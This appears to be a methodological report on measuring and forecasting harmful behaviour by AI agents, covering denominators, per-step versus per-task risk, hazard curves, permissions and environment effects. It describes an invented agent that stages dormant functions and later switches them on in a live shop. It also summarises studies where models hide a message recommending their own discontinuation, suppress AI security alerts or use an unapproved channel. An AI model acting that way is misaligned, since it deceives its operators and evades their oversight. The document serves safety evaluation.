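The agent may even have improved at every stage. Suppose it sometimes stages functions to help with testing and sometimes as a quick fix for a problem in the live shop.

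| Reason for staging | Switched on before training | Switched on after training |
|---|---|---|
| Test aid | 4 of 32 = 12.5% | 0 of 2 = 0% |
| Quick fix | 6 of 8 = 75% | 4 of 6 = 67% |
| All | 10 of 40 = 25% | 4 of 8 = 50% |

For each reason for staging a function, the new version stages fewer functions and switches on a smaller share of them. The share switched on across all reasons doubles because training removed nearly all the test aids, which the agent rarely switched on.

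This problem has misled researchers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) examines how stages of training affect stereotyped answers. The usual measure is the share of stereotyped answers among the questions a model answers, but training also changes which questions it answers. The team had claimed that safety training raises this share. When they retested the claim, they estimated that a change in the answered questions alone could produce a rise of about 4.7 to 7.0 percentage points, and the rise they had seen was within that range.

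Even a randomised medical trial has this problem once some patients have left the risk set. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, describe a hypothetical trial in which a drug halves the yearly risk of relapse or death for half the patients and does nothing for the others, who are at higher risk. In the first year, the treated group's risk is 83% of the untreated group's. By the fifth year it is 78% (calculated here from their figures), although the drug works as before. The drug has kept more of the patients it helps in the risk set, so the remaining patients in the two groups are no longer alike. Dumas and Stensrud recommend comparing risk over the whole period instead, so that everyone who entered the trial is counted.

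For the web shop, the equivalent is the rate per open session, because each session is already open or closed before the agent acts. Opportunities that the agent creates shouldn't be the main basis for comparing models.

The rate after the first step is still worth publishing beside the main one. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) measured two stages for GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5. The models went ahead with a tool call for 21.3% to 44.1% of harmful requests, and 36.5% to 77.9% of the responses after such a call were harmful. A model with rates of 21.3% and 77.9% would respond harmfully to 16.6% of harmful requests, and one with rates of 44.1% and 36.5% would do so for 16.1% (both calculated here). The two models would be almost equally harmful overall, but a developer would need to fix different things in each.

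*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) reports the severity of a model's harmful answers in two ways. The main text uses only unsafe answers as the denominator, and an appendix uses all answers. Training that removed only the mildest unsafe answers would make a model look worse with the first denominator but not with the second.

The invented example also has too few harms for a firm conclusion. If the two versions were equally harmful, 14 harms would split ten to four or more unevenly about 18% of the time. The operator would need about 6,000 open sessions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.5% to 0.2%. But the fall from 40 to eight staged functions is much too large to be chance, so the operator can already conclude that the new version stages less often.

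### Matching tasks and starting states

A rate per open session compares two versions of a model fairly only if they do similar work. Logs from before and after an update may not meet this condition, because people tend to give a better model harder jobs. It is better to run both versions on the same tasks, with the same permissions, harness and limits, and compare the results task by task.

To find out where a difference arises, the evaluator can also start both versions from the same prepared states. If the new version started from the older version's 40 functions and behaved as in the table above, it would switch on 13% of them, compared with the older version's 25%. With the new version's eight functions, the older version would switch on 59% and the new version 50%. The new version would do better on both sets, but by different amounts, so the evaluator should choose the set in advance.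 Complete sessions should remain the main comparison, because a prepared state may lack the agent's own reasons for staging.

The prepared states should come from several points in a session. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports how safely the small model Qwen3-4B behaved after different numbers of earlier steps. The table shows the unsafe share on one benchmark, SODA, before and after the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of safe agent behaviour. These shares are calculated from the paper's safety rates.

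| Earlier steps | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.9% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 17.6% |
| 10 | 32.5% | 14.2% |
| 20 | 27.5% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning cut the unsafe share by more than five-sixths at the start of a session, but only by half after 20 steps. An evaluator who tested only the start would have greatly overestimated the benefit for long sessions.

The fine-tuning also made the model less useful, which can distort a comparison. An agent that gives up early may never reach the live configuration, so its harm rate can fall simply because it does less. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) scores each trajectory separately for safety and helpfulness, because a safety score alone can't show whether a model has become more careful or just less capable. Four models trained for safety and then for helpfulness became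 slightly more helpful in the second round and kept 84% of their safety gains.

### Safer per step, riskier per task

The comparison becomes harder when the newer model also works for longer. Suppose an older model takes 20 steps per task, with a 0.1% chance of harm at each, and a newer one takes 200 steps, with a 0.04% chance at each. If the chances are independent, the probabilities of harm per task are

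older model: 1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰ = 2.0%

newer model: 1 − (1 − 0.0004)²⁰⁰ = 7.7%

The newer model is two and a half times safer per step but almost four times riskier per task. A developer can use the risk per step to judge whether training made the agent more careful at comparable moments, while a shop owner about to hand over a job needs the risk per task.

The owner can also limit how many steps the newer model takes per task. With a limit of 20 steps, the model would cause harm in 0.8% of tasks, and with a limit of 50 it would match the older model's 2.0%. Whether such a limit is sensible depends on how much work the model can finish within it.

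A third way to compare the models is by harms per finished task. Suppose the older model finishes 20% of its tasks and the newer one 80%, and the owner restarts each task until it is done. The older model then needs five attempts per finished task on average and causes about 9.9 harms per 100 finished tasks, while the newer one needs 1.25 attempts and causes about 9.6. An owner who needs all the work done therefore faces about the same risk with either model, which neither the risk per step nor the risk per attempt would show.

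### Forecasting longer sessions

The web shop's operator expects 2,000 open sessions again next year. It expects the average number of staging points per session to double from the original log's six to 12, and the average number of enabling points per staged function to double from three to six, with everything else unchanged.

| Method | Calculation | Harms expected |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per open session | 2,000 × 0.5% | 10 |
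| Pooled rate per decision point | 24,240 × 0.0825% | 20 |
| Separate constant hazards | 2,000 × 3.9% × 40.7% | about 32 |

The rate per session leaves out the extra length entirely. The pooled rate allows for more decision points, but not for the fact that more staging also creates more functions to enable. The third method includes both effects. It uses the hazards from the log, 1/300 for staging and 1/12 for enabling, and calculates the chance that the agent takes each step at least once:

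staging: 1 − (299/300)¹² = 3.9%

enabling: 1 − (11/12)⁶ = 40.7%

For the original length, with six staging points and three enabling points, the same method gives about nine harms, compared with the ten observed. The estimate is slightly low because it treats three as the number of enabling points available, but three is an average that includes sessions in which the harm ended the count early.

Doubling the length therefore multiplies the expected harm by about 3.5. To see why, let q be the probability that the agent passes all its original chances at one stage without taking the step. The probability that it takes the step is then 1 − q. With twice as many chances, it is

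1 − q² = (1 − q)(1 + q)

Doubling the chances to take a step thus multiplies its probability by 1 + q. This factor is almost 2 for a rare step and almost 1 for a step the agent was nearly certain to take. In the web shop, it is 1.98 for staging and 1.77 for enabling, and the product is 3.5. Doubling the chances at every stage of a k-step chain can make the harm up to 2ᵏ times as likely, or up to 32 times for five rare steps.

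The multiplication applies only to stages that get more chances. If the agent merged twice as many changes but each staged function was exposed to no more configuration edits than before, the expected harm would only about double. The same could happen if the agent staged its functions late in the session, when little work remained.

Raising the time limit also has a different effect from giving the agent larger jobs. In the original log, a quarter of enabling points were followed by the end of the session, either because the agent had finished or because the function went live. If the chance of each outcome is the same at every enabling point, raising the limit from five configuration edits to ten increases the share of staged functions that go live only from 25% to 31%, because most sessions end before they reach the old limit. The forecast of 32 assumes jobs that contain twice as much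 work.

### If the hazard changes

The forecast also assumes that the added decision points are as risky as the original ones. The table shows how the forecast changes if the second half of each stage has a different hazard. All figures in the table were calculated for this report.

| Hazard at the added points | Harms expected |
|---|---|
| Zero | 9 |
| Half the original | 19 |
| Same as the original | 32 |
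| Twice the original | 65 |

The original log can't narrow this range much, because only eight sessions reached the fifth enabling point and the agent switched the function on in one of them. That result is compatible with a hazard from below 1% to above 50%.

The added points could be less risky than earlier ones if they come at the end of a job, when the agent is only tidying up. They could also be riskier, because the agent may have run out of approved ways to solve a problem and be more willing to take a shortcut. Bouke reads a chart in OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack as showing that agents used the unapproved message board more often when they were set to reason harder. Participation was about zero at the three lowest settings and about 7% at the highest. This doesn't establish that the added points are riskier, because agents that reason harder may also take more steps and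 so have more chances to use the board.

Researchers have also debated whether ordinary task failures happen at a constant rate. METR describes a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Toby Ord, 2025) suggests that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time, since a longer task has more steps that can end the attempt. The 50% horizon would then work like a radioactive half-life.

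Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which has a shape parameter k. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls over time if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6.

But a falling curve can also come from mixing tasks of different difficulty, as it can from mixing patient and impatient agents in the marshmallow test. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the kinds of curves METR and Hamilton fitted to success against task length cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

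Zhao therefore looks at repeated runs of the same task. In Zhao's model, if the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task. If both succeed more often than that, k is above 1 and the hazard rises during the task. On METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five most capable models in an older release of the data, comparisons between runs from different batches pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human working times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten most capable models showed a clear rise.

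The finding depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as tasks of different lengths having the same spread of difficulty. Zhao also notes that difficulty might grow faster than human working time. More importantly for incident forecasts, a failed task is not a harm, and an agent could become more likely to make mistakes during a session while becoming less likely to switch on the dormant function.

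The choice of curve matters most for rare events. Ord reports that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but that the task length an agent completes 99% of the time is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve. Forecasts that extend a harm rate to much longer sessions have the same uncertainty.

The best check is to run the same job in a short and a long version, many times each. An operator with only a log can estimate the hazards from the shorter sessions and see whether they predict the harms in the longer ones, although the longer sessions may differ in other ways. It also seems wise to repeat the check after every major training run, because training can change how the hazard varies with length. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* reports that the unsafe share fell as the number of earlier steps grew, but that once the model had been fine-tuned,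 the share was higher after five steps than at the start.

### Changing permissions

Suppose the operator withdraws write access to the live configuration from all 2,000 sessions. No session is then open, so the forecast of incidents within single sessions falls to zero. The agent has not changed, so it would still stage about 40 functions.

Those dormant functions would still be in the code when the operator restored access. If later sessions encountered them as often as the original sessions encountered their own, about ten would become active, in addition to the ten harms expected from new chains. The operator should therefore remove the old functions before restoring access.

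If the operator withdraws access from half the sessions, the forecast falls from ten harms to five only when those sessions are typical. In the earlier example, the short sessions produced about 1.7 of the ten harms and the long ones 8.3. Restricting the short sessions would affect as many sessions as restricting the long ones, but would prevent far less harm.

As a rough division for such forecasts, Bouke suggests that training and instructions mainly change how often the agent attempts a harmful step, while permissions and isolation mainly change the yield. But an agent that finds one route blocked may try another.

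Permissions can also change without a decision by the operator. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it act without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Suppose a reviewer in the web shop stops three out of four of the harmful configuration edits they review. If 20% of sessions have no review, 40% of harmful edits take effect. If 40% have no review, 55% take effect, so harm rises by more than a third with the same agent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, which could prevent some of this harm.

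### Measuring the effect of the environment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured how changes in an agent's situation affect its behaviour. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 test environments in which a model could do something its operators would disapprove of. In one, an assistant chooses which workplace messages a chief executive should see, and can hide a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. In another, a spam filter can hide a security alert about AI.

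The experiment varied 12 features of these situations independently and at random. Six were "strategic", meaning they changed what a goal-driven agent would gain or risk by misbehaving. They included a stated goal, a conflict between that goal and the humans' aims, and human review of the agent's actions. The other six included instructions to consult people, irrelevant filler text and the date. The study collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

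A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed the odds of misbehaviour (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). Because the features varied independently, the regression could separate their effects even though many changed at once.

In AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a stated goal and a conflict of goals had the largest effects of the strategic features, each roughly a factor of 1.5. Where either had a clear effect in a particular model and environment, it raised misbehaviour in 92% of cases. Strategic features accounted for about half of the explained changes in behaviour (30% to 70% in most models), though AISI notes that choosing different features might have changed this share.

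The study also varied whether the misbehaviour would achieve its aim, which had little effect. For the web shop, this suggests that an agent might keep attempting the enabling edit even when it can't work, so removing access would lower the yield but not the number of attempts. The evidence is weak, though, because Järviniemi and colleagues described this feature more subtly than the others and don't know whether the models noticed it.

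An operator can't use the study's absolute rates as a forecast, because the first environments typically produced no misbehaviour and the team changed them until some appeared. To avoid biasing the comparisons, the team tested each change on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models. If they had searched for misbehaviour only in a scenario with a threat to the model, for example, removing the threat might have lowered the rate just because they had selected a scenario that produced unusually frequent misbehaviour. Some models also recognised that they were being tested, so even the relative effects may differ in real use.

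With that caution, an operator could apply a relative effect to the shop's own rate. Suppose a new goal in the agent's instructions multiplies the odds of harm by 1.5. If this applies to the session as a whole, the rate rises from 0.5% to 0.75%, or 15 harms in 2,000 open sessions. If the goal instead multiplies the odds at every staging and enabling point, the model with constant hazards predicts about 19 harms instead of nine (calculated here). AISI's environments mostly test a single kind of misbehaviour rather than a chain, so the study doesn't show which calculation is right. To find out, the operator would have to vary the goal in tests of both the staging and enabling steps.

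Some changes in the environment have much larger effects than a factor of 1.5. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models a safe tool and a harmful one that would both complete the task, warned them against the harmful tool, and made the safe one return errors. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool in 15.8% of cases when the tool had an alarming name and in 59.3% when it had a harmless-sounding one, although its function and the warnings were the same. The harmless-sounding name multiplied the odds by almost eight (calculated here). The study singled out o4-mini as one of the models most sensitive to names, so the effect is probably smaller for most others. Still, renaming the web shop's setting from "expose customer records" to "fast mode" could make last year's rate useless for this year's forecast.
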